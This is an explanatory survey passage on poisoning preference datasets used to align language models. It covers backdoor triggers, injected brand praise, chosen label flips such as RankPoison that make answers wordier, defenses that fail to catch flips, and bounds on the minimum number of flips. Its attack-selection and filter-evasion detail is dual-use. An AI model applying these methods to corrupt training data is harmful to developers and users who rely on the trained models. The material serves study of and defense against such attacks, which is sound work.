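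## Poisoned public datasets and direct preference optimization

Many developers train on comparisons that others collected, because collecting their own is expensive. A malicious person who builds or edits a public dataset has more power than a rater in a company's pool, because they can write answers as well as judge them and can study the whole dataset before deciding what to change. If the developer also uses the preferred answers as supervised examples, the poisoned data affects that stage of training too. The percentages in these experiments are shares of comparisons, and a single contributor could supply all the poisoned ones.

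### Injected praise and best-of-N selection

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who wants a model to promote or disparage a subject, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, in answers to ordinary prompts that contain no trigger. They tested 24 attacks, covering six subjects, each with a positive and a negative slant, on two public datasets.

The attacker adds new comparisons without changing the existing ones. The researchers had a language model rewrite preferred answers to mention the subject with the desired slant. At least half of the added comparisons ranked the rewritten answer above one that honest raters had rejected. The rest ranked either the rewritten answer or the rejected one above an answer with the opposite slant. This second group taught the reward model the slant; when the researchers left it out, the model favored any mention of the subject,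 friendly or hostile.

One dataset was Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which infers preferences from votes on Reddit. The attacker added 3,500 comparisons to its 349,000, or 1%. The other was the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data, where the attacker added 2,000 comparisons to the original 44,000, or 4.6%. The rewritten answers were also in the supervised training data, where they made up 5.1% of the SHP examples and 2.3% of the Anthropic ones. SHP has about nine comparisons per question but only one supervised example, so the attack made up a much larger share of its supervised data than of its comparisons.

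The poisoned reward models, with 3 billion parameters, agreed with honest raters about 72% of the time, as clean ones did. But they preferred a rewritten answer to the original preferred answer 88% of the time on the Anthropic data and 90% on SHP, compared with 22% and 65% for clean models. The machine-written answers therefore had an advantage on SHP even without poisoning, perhaps because they read better than Reddit comments. Injecting only 2,000 comparisons into SHP, under 0.6% of the data, still produced a reward model that preferred the rewritten answer 79% of the time.

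To tune an 11-billion-parameter language model, the researchers used best-of-N selection as their reinforcement learning method. For each prompt the model writes 32 answers, the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, and the language model trains on the winners as if they were human-written examples. The researchers did this three times. If the model gives the attacker's kind of answer with probability $c$, and the reward model always ranks such answers first, the chance that one of them wins is

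$$1-(1-c)^{N}$$

With $N=32$, a behavior that appears in 1% of answers wins 28% of the time, and one that appears in 3% wins 62% of the time. The next round starts from this higher rate. A behavior that appears once in 10,000 answers wins only 0.3% of the time, so the language model still has to produce the wanted answer occasionally.

For six of the 24 attacks, the table gives the percentage of test prompts on which the top-ranked answer mentioned the subject with the intended slant.

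| Dataset and attacker's goal | After supervised stage | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, praise Coca-Cola | 7.9% | 55.5% | 97.4% | 99.9% |
| Anthropic, disparage Planned Parenthood | 2.4% | 10.9% | 43.2% | 75.2% |
| Anthropic, disparage Coca-Cola | 0.8% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 11.2% |
| SHP, praise Shell | 31.1% | 84.6% | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| SHP, praise Coca-Cola | 3.2% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
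| SHP, disparage Shell | 5.3% | 6.6% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

The researchers counted an attack as successful if the percentage rose over the rounds and reached at least 10%. By that standard, 18 attacks succeeded, 11 of the 12 positive ones and 7 of the 12 negative ones. In three of the six failures, the reward model was thoroughly corrupted, preferring the rewritten answer at least 87% of the time, but the behavior did not spread to the language model.

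Every attack succeeded when the model mentioned the subject more than 5.3% of the time after the supervised stage. Baumgärtner and colleagues infer that an attacker who can poison only the reward data would probably need a clean model that already mentions the subject about that often. That threshold looks too strict, because praise for refugees started at 3.1% on the Anthropic data and reached 99.7%. But the inference fits the PPO experiments, in which whether a poisoned reward model had any effect depended on what the starting model already tended to generate.

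They also had a clean reward model choose among the poisoned language model's answers. It picked few of the attacker's answers until these made up the majority. Developers could therefore protect themselves by taking reward data and supervised data from different sources, although the researchers did not retrain a model that way. They also did not run PPO. They expect it to be vulnerable too, but an attack may need more poisoned data if PPO draws fewer answers per prompt.

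### Choosing which comparisons to flip

*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty et al., 2025) measured how much an attacker gains under DPO by choosing carefully which comparisons to poison. It repeated Rando and Tramèr's backdoor attack on the same 42,537 harmlessness comparisons, using the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma.

They first trained a DPO model on the clean data and used it to give each comparison a score:

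$$s=\beta\,\big[h(y_w)-h(y_l)\big]$$

As before, $h$ measures how much more likely training has made an answer. A high score means the clean model has learned to strongly favor the preferred answer. The attacker poisons the comparisons with the highest scores and gives the altered dataset to the developer.

GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned models' answers to triggered prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the ratings for Llama 2 after two and five passes through the data.

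| Poisoned share of comparisons | Number, approximately | Random, 2 passes | Chosen, 2 passes | Random, 5 passes | Chosen, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 43 | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 213 | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 425 | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 1,700 | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2,130 | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

After five passes through the data, poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, chosen by score, did as much harm as poisoning 4% chosen at random, but after two passes it had almost no effect. The effect also depends on the model. For Mistral after five passes, a clean reward model's scores for answers with and without the trigger differed by 1.62 when 0.5% of the comparisons were chosen by score and poisoned, and by 4.57 when 1% were. So the attack starts to work at roughly 0.5% if the developer trains for long enough, but it needs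 somewhat more to be reliable. A smaller $\beta$, which lets the model move further from its starting point, also made the attack stronger.

Part of the saving comes from DPO taking larger training steps on records that contradict what the model has learned. The step on a reversed record is proportional to $\sigma(s)$, which is 0.5 at $s=0$ and never exceeds 1, so this effect can at most double a false record's influence compared with a record at $s=0$. It can't explain the whole saving, which was about eightfold.

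The rest probably comes from the content of the comparisons. If the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers held for this dataset, and the researchers were right, reversing randomly chosen labels would reward the more harmful answer in 63% of cases and the safer one in 37%, so much of the poison would cancel out. Comparisons with high scores are more likely to pair a clearly harmful answer with a clearly safe one, so reversing them rewards the harmful answer more often.

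The abstract of *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* contrasts 0.5% poisoned data for DPO with at least 4% for PPO, but this partly compares examples chosen by the attacker with examples picked at random. The preprint reports that with random selection, DPO was no more vulnerable than PPO, and attacks on both needed about 4 to 5%. In these experiments, DPO was therefore more vulnerable only to an attacker who can choose which examples to poison. Sanderson and colleagues later found a larger difference between the two methods on newer models, so the preprint's result may not hold in general.

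Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages make it robust to efficient attacks of this kind. A well-chosen comparison is valuable to an attacker because of the particular texts in it, and DPO trains the language model on those texts. In PPO, only the reward model learns from them, so the advantage of choosing well may be lost before it reaches the language model. Their evidence is that Rando and Tramèr gained nothing by poisoning the comparisons with the largest reward gaps. That selection rule is similar but not identical to the DPO score, and a better rule for PPO may exist.

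Choosing comparisons by score requires the clean dataset and a model much like the developer's. Someone who publishes a dataset has the data and can guess at the model, while an ordinary rater usually has neither. An attacker who guesses wrong would miss most of the best comparisons, because the highest-scoring ones differ between models. Llama 2's had almost no overlap with the others', and Mistral and Gemma shared only 22% of their top 0.5%, though that is far more than chance would produce.

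The attack was much weaker without a trigger. On Mistral, reversing 25% of the comparisons, chosen by score, had about the same effect as reversing 50% at random. Reversing 50% at random leaves labels that carry no information, so the 25% attack mostly erased the safety training without teaching the model to prefer harm.

### The same attack on 22 models

*POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) kept the attacks fixed and varied the model. It tested 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, each trained with one pass of DPO after supervised training on clean data. In both attacks, the trigger was a short everyday phrase at the end of the prompt.

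The first attack poisoned 3% of Anthropic's full preference dataset, about 4,800 of 160,800 comparisons, by rewriting the preferred answer to mention a target (Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration). Success was the increase, compared with a clean model, in the percentage of answers that mentioned the target. Averaged over the four targets, the increase ranged from 0.67 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9 for Qwen-1.5-14B.

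The second attack was designed to degrade one quality of the answers. The researchers used UltraFeedback, which has separate scores for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. They selected comparisons whose two answers were close in overall quality but far apart in the target quality, and labeled the one with the lower target score as preferred. They did this to 5% of the data, about 3,100 of 62,000 comparisons. A separate reward model then scored the tuned models' answers. With the trigger present, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points depending on the model, from clean scores of 41 to 65. Honesty fell by only 0.2 to 12 points at the same poisoning rate.

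Model size did not predict resistance to the first attack. The attack's average success on Qwen-2.5 models was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 31 at 7 billion, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. The larger Yi-1.5 model was slightly safer than the smaller one, and the larger Llama 2 model was much safer, with average attack success falling from 67 points at 7 billion to 12 at 13 billion. Smaller models were somewhat less affected by the second attack.

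These averages hide variation within single models. On Llama-3-8B, success was 86 points for Trump and 6 for Tesla. Fu and colleagues then repeated the Tesla attack with seven other triggers at the same 3% poisoning rate. Success ranged from 5 to 97 points on Llama-3-8B and from 2 to nearly 100 on Qwen-1.5-14B. Triggers that fitted badly with the surrounding text tended to work best. A model that looks resistant to 3% poison in the main results may therefore be resistant only to the trigger used there.

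A developer also can't list in advance every prompt that will trigger the behavior. In another experiment, the trigger was a line stating the year. After training with two years marked as poisoned, the models behaved as badly, or almost as badly, when the prompt gave later years that never appeared in training. Earlier years did not have this effect.

Changing the training method helped little. In a separate test on Llama-2-7B, the average damage to helpfulness and harmlessness was 30 points with DPO and 28.6 with rDPO, a variant designed for datasets with flipped labels. The best of the five methods, IPO, reduced it to 22.7. Poisoned supervised data was again more dangerous than poisoned preference data. When the researchers moved the first attack to the supervised stage, its average success on Phi-2 rose from 3.6 to 86.4 points, and its success on two models that had been more vulnerable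 to begin with rose above 95.

### Poisoning rate and effect

Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% for three models and two targets. They found that the logarithm of the target's frequency rose roughly in a straight line with the poisoned share:

$$\log f = a\,r+b$$

Here $f$ is the fraction of answers that mention the target when the trigger is present, $r$ is the poisoned share of comparisons, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the target. The relationship is log-linear, so each additional percentage point of poisoned comparisons multiplies $f$ by the same factor. For Tesla on Llama-3-8B, the fitted $a$ is 143, which makes the factor about 4.2.

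The next table gives the values from the published fits for Tesla at several rates, along with the success measured at 3% in the main experiment. Clean models almost never mention Tesla, so measured success nearly equals frequency.

| Poisoned share | Phi-2 | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-1.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fitted) | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 0.1% (fitted) | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| 1% (fitted) | 0.19% | 0.25% | 0.30% |
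| 3% (fitted) | 1.2% | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| 3% (measured) | 1.3% | 5.6% | 64.8% |
| 5% (fitted) | 8.0% | 79% | over 100% |

If the relationship holds, there is no threshold below which poisoning has no effect. Even one poisoned comparison in a thousand slightly raises how often the model produces the targeted output. A developer can only decide how large an effect to accept, which might be one answer in a hundred for brand mentions but would be far lower for instructions that could get someone killed.

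Fu and colleagues go further and conclude that even a small amount of poison can change a model's behavior dramatically, but their fits do not show this for very small amounts. On Llama-3-8B, 0.1% poison adds less than one mention of Tesla across the 8,552 test prompts. The danger is that the frequency rises quickly as the share of poison grows. Someone who measured a frequency of 0.25% at 1% poison might feel safe, but at 3% the fitted frequency is nearly 18 times as high.

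On an ordinary scale, such a curve is almost flat at first and then climbs steeply, so an experiment that tests a few widely spaced poisoning rates will seem to show a threshold. Small test sets add to this impression because they can miss rare behavior. With 224 prompts, the number Rando and Tramèr used, a behavior that occurs 1% of the time has about a one in ten chance of never appearing. The 5% poisoning rate at which their backdoor emerged could lie on the steep part of a smooth curve, although PPO may also produce a real threshold, because it can't reward a behavior that the model never produces.

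The fits are too rough to predict a particular case. An exponential curve must fail as the frequency nears 100%, and for Qwen it is wrong by a factor of ten at 3% poisoning. For Trump on Llama-3-8B, it gives an impossible frequency of 189% at 3% poisoning. The evidence also covers only mentions of two names under DPO, and the dose-response curve for harmful compliance could have a different shape.

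### When 10% had little effect

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, by Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), is mainly about poisoned datasets that developers adopt because training on them raises benchmark scores. Most of its experiments use supervised fine-tuning, with attack success rates of 82 to 100% at poisoning rates of 2 to 10%. The researchers also tried DPO on Anthropic's preference data, following PoisonBench's two-stage procedure. They poisoned 10% of the comparisons to make the model express a negative view of AI whenever a prompt was about it. The attack success rate rose from 1% to 30% on Pythia-2.8B and from 1% to 7% on Qwen2.5-7B.

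Both models learned the poisoned comparisons, but their preference for the hostile answers did not carry over to what they wrote on new prompts. After training, Pythia gave the hostile answer a higher probability than the neutral one in 98.7% of the poisoned pairs, up from 6.5% before training. Qwen did so in 99.6%, up from 1.3%.

Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because DPO rewards the gap between two answers rather than the probability of the preferred one. Suppose a model gives one neutral answer once in 10,000 tries and one hostile answer once in a million. Training can reverse their order by making the neutral answer a thousand times rarer and leaving the hostile one unchanged. The model then fits the poisoned record, but it still almost always gives some other answer, usually a neutral one. The earlier two-group example made DPO look more dangerous because it had only two possible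 answers, so making one rarer necessarily made the other more common.

This may explain why DPO attacks that turn refusals into compliance, such as those of Sanderson and colleagues, work better with much less poisoned data. Refusals tend to begin in similar ways, so a model that learns to avoid them can do little except comply, whereas a model that learns to avoid one neutral remark about AI can still make many others.

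The trigger was also harder to learn because the model had to recognize a topic, while most of the other DPO attacks attached a fixed phrase to the prompt. Since a topic isn't secret, honest comparisons about AI could also counteract the poison. But the topic alone can't explain the weak result, because supervised fine-tuning in the same paper, with 5% poison and AI as the trigger topic, produced 99% success on multiple-choice questions. The weak result seems to depend on both a broad trigger and DPO's indirect way of teaching an answer.

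BenchDoor's starting models had gone through clean supervised training, unlike the one in *Best-of-Venom*, and trained on the comparisons for one pass, while Pathmanathan and colleagues used up to five. PoisonBench also used clean supervised data and a single pass. It included Qwen2.5-7B, and with 3% poison the attack's success on that model was 78 points for Starbucks and 2 for Trump. BenchDoor's 7% is well inside that range. BenchDoor also ran each configuration only once, so it's unknown how much a different random seed would have changed the result.

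Which examples are poisoned could matter as much as any of this. In three fine-tuning experiments on Llama-3-8B, *Pick Your Poison* (2026) changed only which examples from the same pool were poisoned, keeping the model, clean data, trigger, target behavior and number of poisoned examples fixed. The attack success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. Selecting too aggressively by a single estimate of influence can also weaken an attack, according to the paper. Pathmanathan and colleagues had seen something similar at low poisoning rates, when a second filter based on gradients made their chosen comparisons less effective. A developer who tests a pipeline with one random batch of poisoned examples may therefore greatly overestimate how much poison it can tolerate from an attacker who has tried many batches.

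## Flipping labels on existing comparisons

A hired rater who only chooses between supplied answers can attack only by misreporting their preferences, which amounts to flipping labels in a dataset that honest raters would have produced. They can't attach a secret trigger to a prompt or write praise for a brand, as someone who poisons a public dataset can. The damage from a given number of flips depends heavily on which labels the attacker flips.

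### Longer answers

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested an attack meant to make a chatbot wordier. Providers often charge by length, so longer answers cost more. The attack was also meant to keep the chatbot safe, because a developer would notice a rise in harmful answers. They used a public dataset of about 330,000 comparisons in which raters had picked the less harmful answer, and trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with PPO.

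Their method, RankPoison, chooses which labels to flip in three steps. It first keeps only comparisons in which the shorter answer won, since flipping these rewards length. Among these, it looks for pairs whose two answers get about the same safety score from a clean reward model. It then flips the pairs with the largest difference in length until it has flipped 5% of the dataset. As a baseline, the researchers flipped 5% at random from the comparisons that passed the first step.

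| Training data | Average answer length (tokens) | Prompts with a longer answer than the clean model's | Answers flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 63.1 | – | 7.4% |
| 5% random flips that favor length | 73.5 | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| 5% flips chosen by RankPoison | 85.6 | 73.1% | 9.9% |
| 5% chosen without the safety step | 116.1 | 82.4% | 16.7% |

The flips RankPoison chose lengthened answers by 36%, while random flips lengthened them by 16%. The random flips also all favored longer answers, so the comparison probably understates how much an attacker gains by choosing which labels to flip. The chosen flips also harmed safety less. But in tests of flip rates from 1% to 20%, RankPoison lost its advantage over random flips at 1%.

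The attack changed the reward model very little. The clean model scored the longer answer higher in 41.5% of test pairs and the poisoned one in 50.2%, so the attack only removed a mild preference for shorter answers. Accuracy at picking the safer answer fell by one percentage point. The effect on the language model was still clear, probably because a model's answers always vary in length, so PPO had longer answers to reinforce from the start, unlike in the backdoor experiments. Training longer with PPO made the attack stronger. In another test, flipping 5% of labels to favor exclamation marks raised their measured frequency in answers from 1.7% to 76.3%.

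A rater who can't write prompts can still tie the behavior to a trigger by using a word that many prompts already contain. Wang and colleagues flipped only comparisons whose question began with a common word. The poisoned model then gave longer answers than the clean one on 70.2% of those questions and 54.4% of the others. Because the trigger was common, a developer could have noticed the attack by testing questions that began with it separately. The reward model's safety accuracy fell from 71.0% to 60.2% on those questions but stayed at about 70% on the others.

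### Promoting or demoting one outcome

In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu and colleagues gave the attacker a narrower goal. A promotion attack takes the outcome that a clean reward model scores lowest and tries to raise it above as many others as possible. A demotion attack tries to push the highest-scoring outcome below as many others as possible. The success rate is the share of other outcomes that the target scores above after a promotion attack, or below after a demotion attack.

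To promote a target outcome, the simpler of the two methods flips comparisons in which the losing outcome resembles the target. To demote the target, it flips comparisons in which the winning outcome resembles it. The other method uses gradients to estimate which flips would change the target's score most. Neither method was best in every case, and the gradient method was too slow for language models.

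They tested four settings: a 7-billion-parameter language model trained to prefer safe answers, simulated robots, Atari games, and product recommendations based on Amazon ratings.

| Setting | Attack | Labels flipped, as a share of comparisons | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model safety | Promote or demote | 0.3% | 100% |
| Recommendations, neural network | Promote or demote | 1% | 60–70% |
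| Recommendations, neural network | Promote or demote | 5% | 100% |
| Recommendations, linear model | Promote or demote | 10% | 100% |
| Hopper (robot) | Demote | 1% | Nearly 100% |
| Hopper (robot) | Promote | 10% | About 90% |
| Reacher and Walker (robots) | Promote | 10% | Just over 50% |
| Atari games | Promote | 5% | Nearly 50% |

In the most extreme case, 0.3% of the safety dataset's roughly 30,000 comparisons is about 90 labels. Wu and colleagues ran this experiment only once because of its cost, while the other results are averages of five runs. They attribute the result to the dataset's limited set of prompts and answers, which produces many identical outcomes, so flipping the labels on answers that match or resemble the target has a large effect. In the robot experiments, each comparison showed two clips of random movement, so this shortcut did not exist and promoting the target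 took far more flips.

The attack also affected the tuned language model. The clean model chose a randomly selected target answer less than 1% of the time. The attack succeeded 93% of the time with 1% of labels flipped and 99% with 5% flipped. If the model was picking from given answers, it didn't have to generate the target itself, which would make this attack easier than planting a backdoor through PPO.

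Test accuracy barely changed in most of these experiments, especially at low flip rates. Wu and colleagues argue that even a drop of more than ten points might not look suspicious in preference data, because people disagree so much.

### Filters that miss the flips

Wu and colleagues then tried four existing defenses. Two search for anomalous records and remove them. A third trains a model once, removes the comparisons it fits worst, and trains again. The fourth, ALIBI, uses techniques from differential privacy to limit how much any one label can affect the model.

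ALIBI was the most effective of the four defenses. With 10% of the labels flipped in the recommendation data, it reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to about 60% for promotion and 40% for demotion. It also helped on two of the three robots. On the language model, none of the three defenses tested made a significant difference, even though the attacker had flipped only 0.3% of the labels. The fourth, an anomaly filter called Meta-Sift, was too slow to run there.

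The third defense failed even though the experimenters set it to remove one and a half times as many comparisons as the attacker had flipped, a number no real developer would know. The defense assumes that the model fits false labels badly. But if an attacker flips most of the comparisons that resemble the target, the model will learn the false labels, and the remaining honest labels will look like errors.

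RankPoison can evade such a filter in another way, because it flips pairs that the clean reward model scores about equally, and a wrong label on a close pair adds little loss. When Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of comparisons with the highest loss, the poisoned model still gave longer answers than the clean one on 65.3% of prompts, down from 73.1%. Harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%, probably because the filter also discarded honest comparisons about safety. Robust losses are a separate approach that changes the training objective instead of removing data.

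### How far one flip moves training

Experiments can't rule out an attack that needs fewer flips than the attacks tested. Yang and colleagues proved lower limits on the number of flips an attack needs against a simplified form of DPO. In their log-linear model, a fixed vector $\psi(x,y)$ of length at most 1 describes each answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The model gives that answer a probability proportional to $e^{\psi(x,y)\cdot\theta}$, and training adjusts only the weights $\theta$.

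For comparison $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be the preferred answer's vector minus the other answer's. Let $s_i$ be the DPO score used earlier, which is high when training has made the model favor the preferred answer. The comparison contributes the following to the gradient of the loss, before and after a flip:

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-s_i)\,\Delta_i \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad +\beta\,\sigma(s_i)\,\Delta_i$$

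Because $\sigma(s)+\sigma(-s)=1$, the difference between the two is always

$$v_i=\beta\,\Delta_i$$

Flipping a label shifts the gradient by the same vector whatever the reward model's current weights are. The flip removes the honest label's contribution to the gradient and adds the false label's. When the reward model gives the honest label a high probability, the false label contributes more, but the honest label it replaces would have contributed less. In this model, an attacker who can only flip labels therefore gains nothing by choosing labels merely because the reward model is confident in them. The effect of a flip depends on how much the two answers differ and in which direction. RankPoison's last step, which looks for large differences in length, fits this well.

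### The smallest number of flips

Suppose the attacker wants training to end at particular weights $\theta^\dagger$. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the clean loss at that point. It is zero if the clean data already lead there, and large if they pull strongly away. Training stops where the gradient is zero, so the attacker needs a set $F$ of flips whose shifts cancel it:

$$\sum_{i\in F} v_i = -g^\dagger$$

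Each answer's vector has length at most 1, so the difference $\Delta_i$ has length at most 2 and each shift has length at most $2\beta$. A sum of vectors can't be longer than their lengths added together, so

$$\|g^\dagger\| \;\le\; \sum_{i\in F}\|v_i\| \;\le\; 2\beta\,|F| \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad |F|\;\ge\;\frac{\|g^\dagger\|}{2\beta}$$

With a gradient of length 20 and $\beta=0.1$, the attacker needs at least $20/0.2=100$ flips. If the attacker accepts a leftover gradient of length $\varepsilon$, the bound becomes $(\|g^\dagger\|-\varepsilon)/(2\beta)$, which is 90 flips for $\varepsilon=2$.

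These exact numbers arise from a dataset of 400 comparisons of the same two answers, A and B, whose vectors have length 1 and point in opposite directions. Honest raters prefer A 300 times and B 100 times. The attacker wants a model that favors neither answer more than the starting model did. At that target every score is zero, so each comparison contributes a gradient of length $\beta/2\times 2=0.1$, and the 200 surplus votes for A add up to a gradient of length 20. The bound requires 100 flips, and 100 are enough because they leave 200 votes on each side. That is 25% of the comparisons, the familiar threshold for chosen flips when honest raters split 75 to 25.

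The loss is a sum over the dataset, so its gradient usually grows with the dataset. With 800 comparisons in the same proportions, the gradient has length 40 and the attacker needs 200 flips, which is still 25% of the comparisons.

A developer can't double the number of flips an attack needs just by halving $\beta$. Yang and colleagues note that a smaller $\beta$ weakens each flip, so canceling a fixed gradient may take more of them. But $\beta$ also scales the honest comparisons' contributions to that gradient. In the example, halving $\beta$ to 0.05 also halves the gradient to 10, so the attack still needs 100 flips.

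The bound also relies on the limit on vector lengths. In Yang and colleagues' experiment on Reddit preferences, with $\beta=1$, the largest shift had length about 3.47, above the theorem's limit of $2\beta=2$. Applying the bound to such data would require dividing by the largest measured shift instead.

### Ruling out an attack

The bound of 100 flips assumes that every shift points straight at the attacker's goal. Real comparisons concern different things, and their shifts partly miss. Yang and colleagues use this to prove stronger guarantees, which they call certificates. Let $B$ be the length of the longest shift, and let $\mu$ be the largest similarity in direction between any two shifts, from 0 for right angles to 1 for the same or opposite directions. No attack with $K$ flips or fewer can succeed if

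$$(\|g^\dagger\|-\varepsilon)^2 \;>\; B^2\big(K+\mu K(K-1)\big)$$

The right-hand side is the greatest squared length that the sum of $K$ such shifts can have. Expanding the square gives $K$ terms of at most $B^2$ and $K(K-1)$ cross terms of at most $\mu B^2$.

With a gradient of 20, $B=0.2$ and no tolerance, the guarantee covers 99 flips if two shifts in the dataset point the same way ($\mu=1$), which is no better than the simple bound. Yang and colleagues measured $\mu=0.807$ in a random sample of 401 Reddit comparisons, which would raise the guarantee to 111 flips. In a sample selected to contain dissimilar comparisons, $\mu$ was 0.263, which would raise it to 193. If every shift were at right angles to the others, the guarantee would cover 9,999 flips.

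This also helps explain why choosing which comparisons to flip does more damage than flipping at random. A hundred equal shifts in the same direction move the gradient ten times as far as a hundred at right angles to one another. Random flips also tend to push in a shared direction, but it is opposite to what the honest data taught overall, so they mostly weaken the model's preferences instead of steering it toward a new goal.

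This certificate is weak when the dataset contains near-duplicates, because $\mu$ depends only on the most similar pair. A single duplicated comparison sets it to 1. The second certificate avoids this by using the spectral norm of the shifts, which measures how strongly they collectively align along one direction. It rules out $K$ flips if $\|g^\dagger\|-\varepsilon$ exceeds $\sqrt{K}$ times that norm. It can still underestimate how many flips an attack needs. In the example with 400 identical comparisons, the spectral norm is 4, so the certificate rules out attacks with up to 24 flips, while the true minimum is 100.

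Failing both tests does not mean that an attack exists. Finding the smallest successful set of flips is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This gives little protection in practice, because an attacker can use approximate methods. Yang and colleagues planted seven flips among 50 Reddit comparisons and computed the gradient those flips would cancel. Both of their algorithms recovered all seven, the slower one in 0.7 seconds. Because they built the target from known flips, the experiment tests how well the algorithms search, not how many flips a harmful target would need.

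### Injection and cheaper flips

The injection theorem mentioned earlier, in which the number of comparisons an attacker needs grows linearly with the dataset, comes from Nika and colleagues' 2025 paper. Injection takes more records than flipping, 200 instead of 100 in the example, but it lets the attacker write answers whose vectors point in exactly the right direction instead of having to use existing pairs.

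Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, asked how many of an attacker's flips are unnecessary. They consider a reward model that scores answers by weighting a fixed list of features. Its trained weights depend on the labels only through one sum per feature. Anthropic's full preference dataset has 160,800 comparisons, while the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has only 4,096 features, so many different labelings lead to the same reward model. Given any set of flips, an attacker can look for a smaller set that produces the same 4,096 sums.

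If labels could take fractional values, this search would be a convex optimization problem, which standard software solves reliably. Real labels are binary, so Kusaka and colleagues round the solution, which makes the match approximate. They also derived lower and upper bounds on the minimum number of flips. In simulations, the method reduced the number of flips once there were roughly five times as many comparisons as features.

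They then applied the method to RankPoison's flips of 5% of the labels and trained language models with DPO. The length increases below are relative to a model trained on clean labels.

| Dataset | Model (number of features) | Reduction in flips | Length increase, original flips | Length increase, reduced flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (160,800 comparisons) | Phi-3.5-mini (3,072) | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
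| Anthropic | Llama-2-7B (4,096) | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| Anthropic | Llama-2-13B (5,120) | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (73,907 comparisons) | Phi-3.5-mini (3,072) | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-7B (4,096) | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-13B (5,120) | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |

The method modestly reduces the share of comparisons the attacker needs to flip, at best from 5% to about 3.5%. On Anthropic's data the attack also became weaker, and for Phi-3.5-mini its effect fell by half while the number of flips fell by less than a third. The theory predicts an unchanged effect only when the model's features stay fixed, but DPO trained the whole network, which can change the features. On a third dataset, with 3,820 comparisons, the method did not reduce the number of flips needed, because the models had more features than training comparisons.

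Kusaka and colleagues also proved that, with fixed features, a richer set of features can raise but never lower the minimum number of label flips needed to reach the same reward. Consistent with this, the savings in the table shrink as the number of features grows.

### Why so few flips can be enough

As in other concentrated attacks, the minimum grows only with the number of comparisons on the attacker's topic. Suppose the 400 comparisons of A and B belong to a dataset of 30,000, and the other 29,600 concern unrelated subjects with separate features. If the target agrees with the clean model on everything else, the contributions of those 29,600 to $g^\dagger$ cancel out. Its length is still 20, and 100 flips, now 0.33% of the dataset, are still enough.

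That is close to the 0.3% in Wu and colleagues' most extreme result. The match is a coincidence, since we don't know how many comparisons were relevant to their target, but the mechanism is probably similar. Their target was a single answer, and the data contained many near-copies of it.

The theoretical results also assume a more specific goal than most attackers have. Yang and colleagues' bound and certificates apply to one exact set of weights, and Kusaka and colleagues' method reproduces one exact reward function. An attacker who wants longer answers can aim for whichever model gives them and takes the fewest flipped labels to reach. To rule out a harmful behavior, a developer would have to certify against every model that shows it, including those closest to the clean model.

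The other large assumption is that the features are fixed. Training a neural network changes its features too, so the effect of a flip depends on the current weights. Yang and colleagues show that their formula still holds for any given weights but no longer guarantees where training ends. They also show that a flip shifts the gradient of a linear reward model by a fixed vector, though that model affects the chatbot only through reinforcement learning. Kusaka and colleagues considered a network flexible enough to learn whatever features suit the attacker. In that worst case, the attacker has to match one sum instead of thousands, which could take very few flips, but they regard this as too pessimistic for real training.

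In the recommendation experiment, completely corrupting the linear model required flipping 10% of the labels, while the neural network required only 5%, although their accuracy on clean data was almost the same (91.5% and 92.3%). This suggests that a theory of linear models may overstate how much poisoning a neural network can withstand. But the robot and Atari experiments also used neural networks, and promotion attacks on several of them were only half successful at 5 or 10%, so the data seem to matter at least as much as the type of model.

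### From flips to raters

All these attacks assume that the attacker can search the whole dataset and flip whichever labels best serve the attack. This assumption fits someone with access to the finished records better than a hired rater, who can misreport only the comparisons they receive.

Suppose 70 raters share the 30,000 comparisons at random, including the 400 about A and B. Each rater sees about six of those 400 and would honestly choose A in about four. Flipping 100 choices from A to B then takes 23 or 24 malicious raters, so an attack that changes 0.33% of the comparisons can require 33% of the raters. The attack would also be very hard to spot, because each malicious rater lies in about four of some 430 judgments.

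Wu and colleagues give a real example with a pool of that size. Their safety dataset came from a project in which 70 raters labeled about 330,000 question-answer pairs, so four malicious raters could poison nearly 6% of it, far more than 0.3%. But if the work is assigned at random, the four hold only about 6% of the comparisons on any one subject. In the example with 400 comparisons, they would have about 23 and could make 17 useful flips, well short of 100. They would do better with a goal such as longer answers, which almost any comparison can serve.

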